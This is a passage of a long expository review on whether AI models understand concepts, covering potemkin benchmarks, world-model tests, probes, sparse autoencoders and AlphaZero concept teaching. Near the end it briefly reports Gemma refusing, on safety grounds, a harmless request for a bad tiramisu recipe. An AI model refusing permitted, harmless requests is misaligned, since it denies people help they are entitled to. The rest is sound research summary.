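Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled the gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

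The potemkin rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly after defining a concept correctly. When the task is to judge examples, a model that guesses would get half of them right, so the researchers doubled the rate for that task to make a score of 1 equivalent to guessing.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
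| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. But the post halves all three rates, although the paper describes doubling only for the first task.

The post's more serious objection is that the study has no human comparison group. People also memorise definitions that they can't apply, though the post's author doubts that they would be wrong 20% to 30% of the time. The lack of a comparison matters a great deal because an error counts as a potemkin only if no person who gave the correct definition would make it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that they think such a person wouldn't make. The examples are convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases, where the models had to judge 40 posts from a Reddit forum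 on which people ask whether they are overreacting. Someone who can define a bias might disagree with an expert about whether a stranger's post shows it. The study therefore shows that models often fail to apply concepts they can define, but not how much larger this gap is than in people.

One could also object that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding it. The researchers therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass. Models that passed did only slightly better on further examples.

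A model could make these errors because it has a wrong but consistent idea of the concept, or because its idea changes from one use to the next. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judge in a separate query whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. The rate was 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and under 2% for o3-mini, two reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 still got about half of the editing tasks wrong, so inconsistency can't explain all the errors.

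In another test, models that had answered exam questions correctly wrote follow-up questions, answered those and graded their own answers. Their grades were wrong or contradicted their answers 31% of the time. For example, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer as wrong. The researchers count every such conflict as a misunderstanding, but a conflict can also be a slip, as it usually is when a person adds up a bill twice and gets different totals.

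The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. A related test, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), found a similar weakness. Models noticed when someone used a term in the wrong context, but they often missed that a definition was incomplete and rejected some correct definitions. *Agentic Large Language Models* takes such evidence to mean that models' understanding in use is "real but uneven". The potemkin data are public, so someone could rerun the test on current models and on people to see how much of the gap remains and whether people have it too.

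### Does a concept stay the same from task to task?

Researchers can also check whether a model organises its concepts in the same way across tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used three standard methods from cognitive psychology to estimate how people and models organise concepts. People's results were similar across methods, cultures and languages. Judged by any one method, the models looked fairly human-like, but a single model's results varied more between methods than people's did.

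Two studies could each report a good match with people even if the model organised the concepts differently in each. For example, a model might group roses with tulips when it rates similarity, as people do, but with wine and chocolates when it picks the odd one out. A study that used only ratings would miss this change. However, a model may also give inconsistent results because it misreads the instructions for one of the tasks, which is a problem with how it handles the test more than with its concepts.

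The 2023 study tested models that companies have long since replaced. The more recent study found that models rate the emotional side of words much as people do but seldom list it. This suggests that the problem remains, although that study did not repeat the 2023 comparison.

### Good directions from a bad map

A model may also perform a task almost perfectly without learning the facts the task seems to require. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan without giving them a map. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third from routes with random turns.

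All three networks seemed to have learned the streets. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible, even though it had not seen those pairs of start and destination before.

Legal moves can be weak evidence of understanding, though. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game of Connect Four played on a board 1,000 rows high until the board is full. A program that drops each disc into one of the seven columns at random, without keeping track of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

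The researchers therefore looked at longer sequences of turns. If two routes with the same destination lead to the same corner, the same continuations are possible from there, so a network with a correct map should accept the same ones after both. If the routes lead to different corners, it should identify the continuations that only one of them allows. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

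| Training routes | Same corner treated as the same | Different corners told apart | Valid routes, 10% of turns forced | Valid routes, 75% of turns forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

(In the two columns of scores, 1 is perfect.) Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the third network's routes implied. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then added random errors to routes from the real map, at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

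The errors might still have a cause other than a bad map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the third network and found an accurate map of Manhattan. The network made illegal turns mainly when it lost track of its position. The trips that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map were also much longer than those in training, with a median of 32 turns instead of 9. A driver with a perfect map can still get lost, so bad routes don't prove how accurate the map is any more than good routes do. But the third network had done best, so this finding doesn't show that the other two, which could hardly cope with detours, had equally good maps.

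Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave large language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues would fit, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test of consistency.

### What carries over to a new task

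People who understand how something works can usually apply that knowledge to a new problem after seeing only a few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this to test what a network has learned. They trained a network on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. In the simulation, those positions followed from Newton's law of gravitation:

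F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and the sun from their masses and the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should need little help to predict the force. The researchers trained it further on 1% of the correct forces for our own solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor.

They then trained it on the forces in thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. The task was possible, because the search found Newton's formula every time from the predictions of a simple program that received the true masses, positions and speeds.

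The researchers also tested networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When one of these networks had to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. Its training had rewarded only legal moves, which did little to make the network distinguish between boards that allowed the same moves.

Some of what the networks learned did carry over to a new task. One network that had been trained on games was then trained to tell which colour had more pieces on the board. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the same type of network without the earlier training on games. A network can evidently learn a lot about the board without representing it fully.

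A small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. The researchers gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had it fill in the rest. But they didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so a model could know Newton's law and still fail because it didn't realise the law applied.

It is also unclear whether failing the orbit test makes a network less like a person. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses long before Newton's law, so he could not have used that law to predict the forces either. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the original network's failure had much to do with its design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate which were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and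 added some noise during training. Networks given the last 100 positions then represented the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler did, while those given only the last two represented the forces, as Newton did.

The Kepler-like networks made better long-range predictions, so the researchers would have missed the network that represented the forces if they had chosen the most accurate one. But Liu and colleagues read these quantities from the networks' internal activity, which doesn't show that a network could apply them to a new task.

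### When the test is unfair to the model

Testers who are wary of overrating models can underrate them instead. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of this mistake. In the first, auxiliary oversight, a tester overlooks that something other than a lack of competence has lowered the model's score. In the second, mechanistic chauvinism, a tester denies that a competence is genuine because the model achieves it differently from people.

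In the sentence "The roses that the gardener near the gates holds are red", the verb "holds" must agree with "gardener", not "gates" or "roses". Lappin reports a 2022 study in which language models did worse than chance on long nested sentences of this kind, while people generally did better. But only the people had received instructions. Andrew Lampinen gave two models a prompt with two example sentences, which contained less information than the people's instructions. With this prompt, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better on almost all of the sentences.

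Similar factors may explain some of the potemkin errors. GPT-4o had to complete its poem without a chance to revise, whereas a person might try several words and cross out the ones that don't rhyme. The model could evidently tell that its word didn't rhyme, since it gave the right answer when asked. But almost any failure could be excused this way, so someone who suspects such a factor should remove it and run the test again, as Lampinen did.

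Lappin's example also helps with the second mistake. People struggle with nested sentences partly because their memory is limited, while a model keeps the whole sentence available. This difference is not a good reason to call the model worse at grammar, but it does matter to the claim that the model understands grammar as people do. Similarly, potemkin errors are evidence that a model's grasp of a concept differs from a person's, but not that the model has no grasp of it.

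### How to make a behavioural test more informative

New cases help to rule out memorised answers. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended. If a model gets 300 randomly chosen new cases right, its error rate on such cases is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But random cases may miss a rare kind of error. Testing the leap year rule on 100 different years, chosen at random from 1901 to 2100, would have only a 50% chance of exposing the program that memorised 1900 and 2000, while one question about 2100 would expose it.

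Testing a concept with several different tasks helps rule out the possibility that a model can handle only one kind of question about it. For example, a tester could ask the model to define a leap year, list the leap years between 2090 and 2110, correct a faulty calendar and count the days between two dates. A model that did all of these correctly would be using the rule much more widely than one that could only recite it.

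Comparing errors is the most direct check on whether a human exam suits a model. Suppose that a person and a model each get 90 of 100 questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about 1, and so would agree on 82. If they were in fact both wrong on 6, they would both be right on 86 and agree on 92. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far this exceeds chance:

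κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human ceiling is the kappa for pairs of people. Comparing the wrong answers also helps, because a person and a model may both fail a question just because it is hard. An exam written for people is a reasonable way to test a model on a concept if, on new cases and in several tasks, the model's errors resemble people's as closely as one person's resemble another's.

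## Can a model's picture of the world be read from its internal activity?

The network that learned from random taxi rides took routes that implied a badly wrong map of Manhattan, but researchers found an accurate map in its internal activity. Examining a model's internal activity can therefore correct a conclusion based on its behaviour. Researchers do this mainly by training a probe to read a property from the activity, breaking the activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, or changing the activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

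### Training a probe

A probe is a small program that estimates one property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activity contains the difference between flowers and other things. The researcher runs many words through the model, records the activations in one layer, and labels each word 1 for a flower or 0 for anything else. Fitting then finds the weights that best turn the activations into the labels. A linear probe has the form

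ŷ = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w a list of weights, b an offset and ŷ the estimate. In toy network A, rose was (11, 1), tulip (11, 6) and hammer (1, 1). Weights of 0.1 and 0 with an offset of −0.1 give 1 for both flowers and 0 for the hammer. A real probe has thousands of weights and can memorise its examples, so the researcher has to test it on other words.

The best-known early case involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal next moves from 20 million random games. It was given only lists of moves, with no indication that a board existed. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the rate was just 0.02% when the researchers excluded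 from training all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, misclassified as few as 1.7%. A probe this flexible might work out the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers also trained probes on a network with random weights. Those misclassified 25% of squares, which suggests that the trained network had done most of the computation needed to work out the board.

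### A probe finds what its designer labelled

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network represents the board in a simple linear form, contrary to what Li and colleagues had concluded. Li and colleagues had labelled discs as black or white, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe can't pick out black with a single set of weights. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

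The same thing can happen with longitude. Places at 179° east and 179° west are close together, but an ordinary scale puts them at opposite ends. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found a stronger correlation with true longitude (0.93) when it treated longitude as a circle.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, because the model may divide things into categories the researcher didn't test. Trying several versions of the label and more flexible probes helps, provided that the same probes fail on an untrained network.

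### Maps and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places from around the world through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They then used ridge regression to fit linear probes that predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. On places left out of the fitting, the probe for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in position. Another probe explained 84% of the variation in the years when historical figures died. For places within New York City, however, a probe explained only 36% of the variation in position.

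Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that such a probe could mislead. If the model records only which country a place is in, the probe can learn from its labels where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre, so the map would be in the probe and not in the model. They tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. The probe still did much better than chance, but it usually placed a missing country in the right direction from other places but not in the right position. They called this weak evidence for a map in the model.

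Later work made the result look less remarkable. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, based on which words it tends to appear near, and no network processes the name. A second set of vectors, from Wikipedia, had a separate list for each place or person, even when several shared a name.

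| | Latitude / longitude explained | Typical error | Year of death explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km | 54% |
| Static vectors for places and people | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km | 80% |
| Llama-2 with 7 billion weights | 89% / 90% | 758 km | 82% |

Llama-2 has more precise information about places. But knowing only each place's country is enough to explain about 96% of the variation, so a high score mostly shows that the probe gets the country right. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's estimates and the true positions was only 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude. Barenholtz leaves open whether language models have a map, since their advantage could come from richer word associations or from something else.

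The same control matters for inner states. Anthropic researchers had decoded characters' emotions from the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that avoided naming the emotion. Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on stories that another model had written under the same instructions. They identified the right emotion from a set of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. A story about grief uses words that often occur with "grief", even if it never uses the word itself.

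Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics contain maps and calendars at all. They start from the ratio P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b)), which also appears in the argument for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Suppose that for any two months this ratio depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from these statistics then follow regular waves. For month number m, the two main coordinates are proportional to

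cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

so the months form a circle, with December next to January. The circle survived even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

A map learned from word statistics could still be a real representation, since people also learn where most countries are from what others say, write and draw. The important question is whether the model uses the map, which a probe cannot show.

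### Changing the activity

A probe for flowers would work just as well even if no later layer used the activations it reads. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers change those activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

Li and colleagues adjusted the Othello network's activations until the probe reported one disc as flipped. They then compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, it made 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. This also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could not have been recalling anything from training. Nanda and colleagues needed only a single addition in each layer,

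x′ = x + αv

where v is the direction for "mine" or "yours" and α sets the size of the push. Their error was 0.10.

In the second half of a game, though, Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. The board therefore does not fully explain how the network finds legal moves. They suggest that the network may use shortcuts at this stage, because an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on.

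Results for language models are less clear-cut. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports that moving a small model's activity for a city towards the city's true location improved the model's predictions of the city's country. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which pushing the activity away from the right coordinates worsened answers about the country. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), pushing activity along directions for spatial relations had the intended effect in all 100 cases for "above", but in 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". The model may not use a direction for "behind", or the researchers may have found the wrong one.

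A successful intervention can mislead too. A large enough change can produce activity that never occurs normally, and the model may respond through a mechanism it doesn't otherwise use. One control is to make an equally large change elsewhere. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activity of one unit that tracked dates, which changed the decade Llama-2 predicted for a song, a film and a book. They compared this unit with nine others in the same layer. Researchers can also copy in activity from another sentence, which keeps the values realistic, or remove the property and check whether the model gets worse at tasks that need it.

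### Finding features without labels

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of properties to look for. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. Its first half turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature values z, most of them zero. Its second half adds up one fixed pattern for each active feature:

x̂ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the patterns, and c is an offset. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

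average of ‖x − x̂‖², with no more than k features active per input on average

If k is small, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well only by finding patterns that recur across many inputs. It might represent the activations for "rose" as a sum of patterns that a researcher would call "flower", "red" and "gift". Some versions penalize active features instead of setting a fixed limit on them.

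A person or another model names each feature, usually based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. The name may fit those inputs and little else, as with the image network's "animal" dimension. Other names may also fit, as with the feature for taste or food that Chlapanis and colleagues found.

A researcher labeling a feature should check examples from the whole range of its activation. Suppose the 50 sentences that activate a feature most strongly are all about roses, but only 60 of 200 sentences chosen at random from all those that activate it are about roses. The label "roses" would then fit about 30% of the sentences that activate the feature. The researcher should also look for sentences about roses that don't activate it, and use new sentences for both checks.

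Sparse autoencoders can also miss features. Othello is a good test because researchers know what the network represents. In a 2024 report by Robert Huben and colleagues, cited in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the board. Later autoencoders did better, but the type still matters. Cao and colleagues used the distance the network's activity moved from one turn to the next to detect illegal moves. Given one illegal and one legal move, this measure ranked them correctly about 68% of the time. The best of eight types of autoencoder raised this to about 75%, but only some of the eight improved on the original activity.

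### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

An Othello board is simple and has only one correct description. A sense of what could happen in the real world is much closer to what people mean by understanding the world. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models distinguish events such as cooling a drink with ice (commonplace), with snow (improbable), with fire (impossible) and with yesterday (nonsensical).

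They looked for the directions in a simpler way than by training a probe. They gave a model two sentences that differed only in category, recorded its activity at the final full stop of each, and subtracted one from the other. Averaging these differences over many pairs gave one direction for each pair of categories:

v = average of (x₁ − x₂)

To classify two new sentences, the researchers checked which one produced model activity further along the direction v. They took the directions from the sentences in *Shades of Zero* (2025) and tested them on three other sets of sentences, which broke different rules. For example, the first set violated physical laws, and another included a person born with wings.

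The directions worked as well as or better than the probability the model gave each sentence. Those probabilities fall on average from commonplace to nonsensical sentences, but related words can distort them. A model may assign a higher probability to "the scientific research was funded by the microscope" than to the same sentence with "traveler", although of the two, only a traveler could fund research. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, the directions separated even improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

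Some of the test pairs also pass Barenholtz's control. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical. The models' activity reliably distinguished the two sentences, so it must reflect who did what.

The directions worked well on new kinds of sentence only in models with at least 2 billion weights. Four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, so newer training may explain part of the difference. The distinctions also appeared in a sensible order as models grew or trained for longer. The distinction between nonsense and everything else appeared first, and the distinction between the improbable and the impossible appeared last.

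People often disagree about where these categories end. Lepori and colleagues measured each sentence's position along three of the directions and used a regression to predict what share of people would choose each category. They tested the regression on a sentence they had left out when fitting it. The table shows some results for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights.

| "Someone is about to …" | People who said it was possible | Estimate from the directions | Estimate from sentence probability |
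|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

Lepori told Brown University that where people were evenly split, the models also assigned roughly 50%. Those estimates actually came from a regression that was fitted to people's answers to other sentences. The result still shows that the models' activity places disputed events between the clear ones, although the researchers' four labels did not require it to.

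The evidence that models use these directions is weaker. Lepori and colleagues pushed two models along them while the models completed 30 sentences. For "Someone measured the furniture using a", one model normally suggested a tape measure, but when pushed towards "impossible" it suggested a telescope and a microscope. On average, the completions became less probable as the push moved from improbable to impossible to nonsensical. Any strong disturbance might make a model write something odd, but the researchers compared these pushes with no push, not with an equally strong push in a random direction. They call this evidence preliminary.

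### Comparing two systems by their concepts

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure how similar two systems' representations are overall, but not which features they share. Researchers have tried to identify the shared features with sparse autoencoders. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) argues that these researchers use "alignment" to mean different things.

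In one sense, two systems align if the features of the first are enough to rebuild the activity of the second. Dhimoila and colleagues call this translation. In the other, the same features are active in both systems for the same input, which they call concept consistency. For an input that produces activity x₁ in one system and x₂ in the other, with features z₁ and z₂, the two conditions are

translation: D₂z₁ + c₂ ≈ x₂

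concept consistency: z₁ ≈ z₂

Two systems can have the same overall distribution of feature activity without agreeing on each input. For example, both might activate a "flower" feature for 5% of pictures, but for different pictures.

Under ideal conditions, translation and concept consistency imply each other. Dhimoila and colleagues trained autoencoders on several image models to test whether this held in practice.

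| What the training rewarded | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency only | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, with 1 in 100 inputs paired, plus matching distributions | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Neither kind of alignment reliably produced the other. Matching the distributions without paired inputs gave a concept consistency of zero, but adding a few pairs fixed this.

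So even if a model's features predict a person's responses, the person may not have the same features. It would help to know which features match, because a model might share people's features for the shape and colour of a rose but not for its scent, and a single similarity score might not show this difference.

The framework has not yet been used to make such a comparison with people. Volunteers helped check it by matching features from different models, and they were better at matching features with high alignment scores. But they saw only the pictures that activated each feature most strongly. The method also rewards the autoencoders for finding matching features, so a high score shows that a shared description of the two systems exists, not that either system naturally divides the world that way. It focuses on shared features, so it reveals little about those that only one system has.

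### What internal evidence adds to behaviour

Internal evidence can distinguish between models that give the same answers. Suppose two household robots both throw out sour milk. In the first robot's internal activity, engineers find a direction that separates spoiled food from fresh, including foods that weren't part of the search. Shifting the activity toward "spoiled" makes the robot throw out fresh milk, and removing the direction makes it keep sour milk. Random changes of the same size have neither effect. In the second robot, the only direction with these effects depends on the date on the label. The engineers then have good reason to expect the robots to differ on milk that sours before its date, even if they have never tested any.

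These experiments would show that the first robot has the human distinction and uses it, but not that it uses no others. It might also separate foods by some property of their packaging that people have no word for, and keep certain spoiled foods because of it. A probe for spoilage would not reveal this, because nobody would have labelled the property. A sparse autoencoder might, but it could also miss the feature, or the engineers could give the feature a misleading name. The probe would still be accurate, and the interventions would still work on every food the engineers tried.

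## How can people check concepts that they do not share with the model?

The household robot's engineers can search its activity for "spoiled" because people already sort food into spoiled and fresh. They can't search for a distinction that nobody has drawn, so they could find every human concept they look for and still miss others that the model uses.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, warn that even the concepts people find in a model may not be what they seem. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a network unit whose activity rose and fell with how positive a text was, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages readers to assume that the unit's activity would match their own judgment of every text, which nobody has shown.

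### How a language model tracks the width of a line

Many texts that language models learn from, such as emails and computer code, have line breaks that keep every line within a fixed width. A person typing such a text can see how much room is left on the line, but a model receives only token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token has. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku still breaks lines in the right places, and Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*.

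Suppose the lines of a text are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", followed by a full stop. With the full stop and the space before it, the word would add ten characters and bring the line to 52, so the line has to break first. The model must estimate the maximum width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

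The researchers began with probes and made little progress. They hadn't thought to separate the width of the line from the number of characters so far, and they didn't know where in the text to look for either. They then used a relative of the sparse autoencoder and found ten features that each responded to a range of positions in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65.

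Even a successful probe could have misled researchers. The model's average activity for character counts from 1 to 150 follows a curve that twists through about six dimensions. Yet a linear probe can predict the number of characters so far almost perfectly, explaining 98.5% of the variation, which suggests that the model keeps the count on a simple scale like a ruler. The curve keeps 41 distinct from 42 without requiring enormous values for 150. It also lets the model compare two counts by rotation. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens, rotate the curve for the current count until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads then respond most when the edge of the line is near.

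To test this account, the researchers replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. They also created an illusion using the marks "@@", which can indicate a new place to start counting in records of changes to computer code. When they inserted these marks into ordinary prose, some of the attention heads that normally attend to the start of the line also attended to the marks, and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

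People don't normally judge a line by how many characters it has left, but they can easily check the number. A short program can calculate it for any line, so the researchers could produce as many labels as they wanted once they knew what to label. Finding out what to label was difficult because dozens of features looked vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on artificial texts with known widths. Another model may not be able to work this out reliably. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on other models, found that automatically written labels often miss what a feature does in the counting.

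### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

No short program can label the ideas behind a strong chess move. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack, then tried to teach those concepts to some of the world's best players.

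They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so these positions probably involved something AlphaZero had learned late. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it had rejected, and looked for a direction v in its internal activity that was stronger along the preferred one at every step:

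minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activity at step t of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ is the activity at the same step of a rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in v, and keeping it small gives a direction that involves few units. In practice there has to be some margin between the two sides, because otherwise an all-zero v would satisfy every condition. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, and in either case nobody has to say what the concept is.

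Many of the directions found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they collected example positions. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. If a concept is useful, the student should improve more than it would after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

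To find out whether a concept was new, they tried to rebuild v from the network's activity on grandmasters' games, and then from its activity on AlphaZero's own games:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

The researchers kept a concept only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games fit it with less error than patterns from human games, no matter how many patterns the fit used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The comparison is a reasonable test of whether people play an idea, but people may know ideas that they seldom play.

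Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation or indication of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
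|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which is too small for eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles. It should be at least about 0.3. At that minimum, the improvement would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

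The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as looking for moves that seem unnatural. Schut and colleagues consider this possible, though less likely for players who already search for such moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have shown whether this happened, but the study didn't have one.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still stand better. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and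 two of four afterwards.

The researchers acknowledge that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another based on the same concept. A person can apparently learn to use a concept that nobody can define. In chess, people can still check that the concept is worth learning, because the system that uses it wins games. They rarely have such a clear test for a model's concepts of illness or danger.

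### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words for concepts that people do not share with the model. They accept that a long enough description in existing words might work too, but compare this to having to describe a house every time because there is no word for it. A single word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". Unlike the name "sentiment neuron", a new word has no familiar meaning, so it reminds people that they haven't yet established what the concept covers.

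One method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To capture what Gemma, a Google model, rates as a good answer, researchers had it write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained the new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good, using the new word for "good", Gemma scored its answers 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. Asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. The training never paired the new word with "not", so the word evidently combined with ordinary English to some extent.

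Such a word lets people call up a concept and observe its effects, but it doesn't tell them what the concept is.

### Asking the model for a translation

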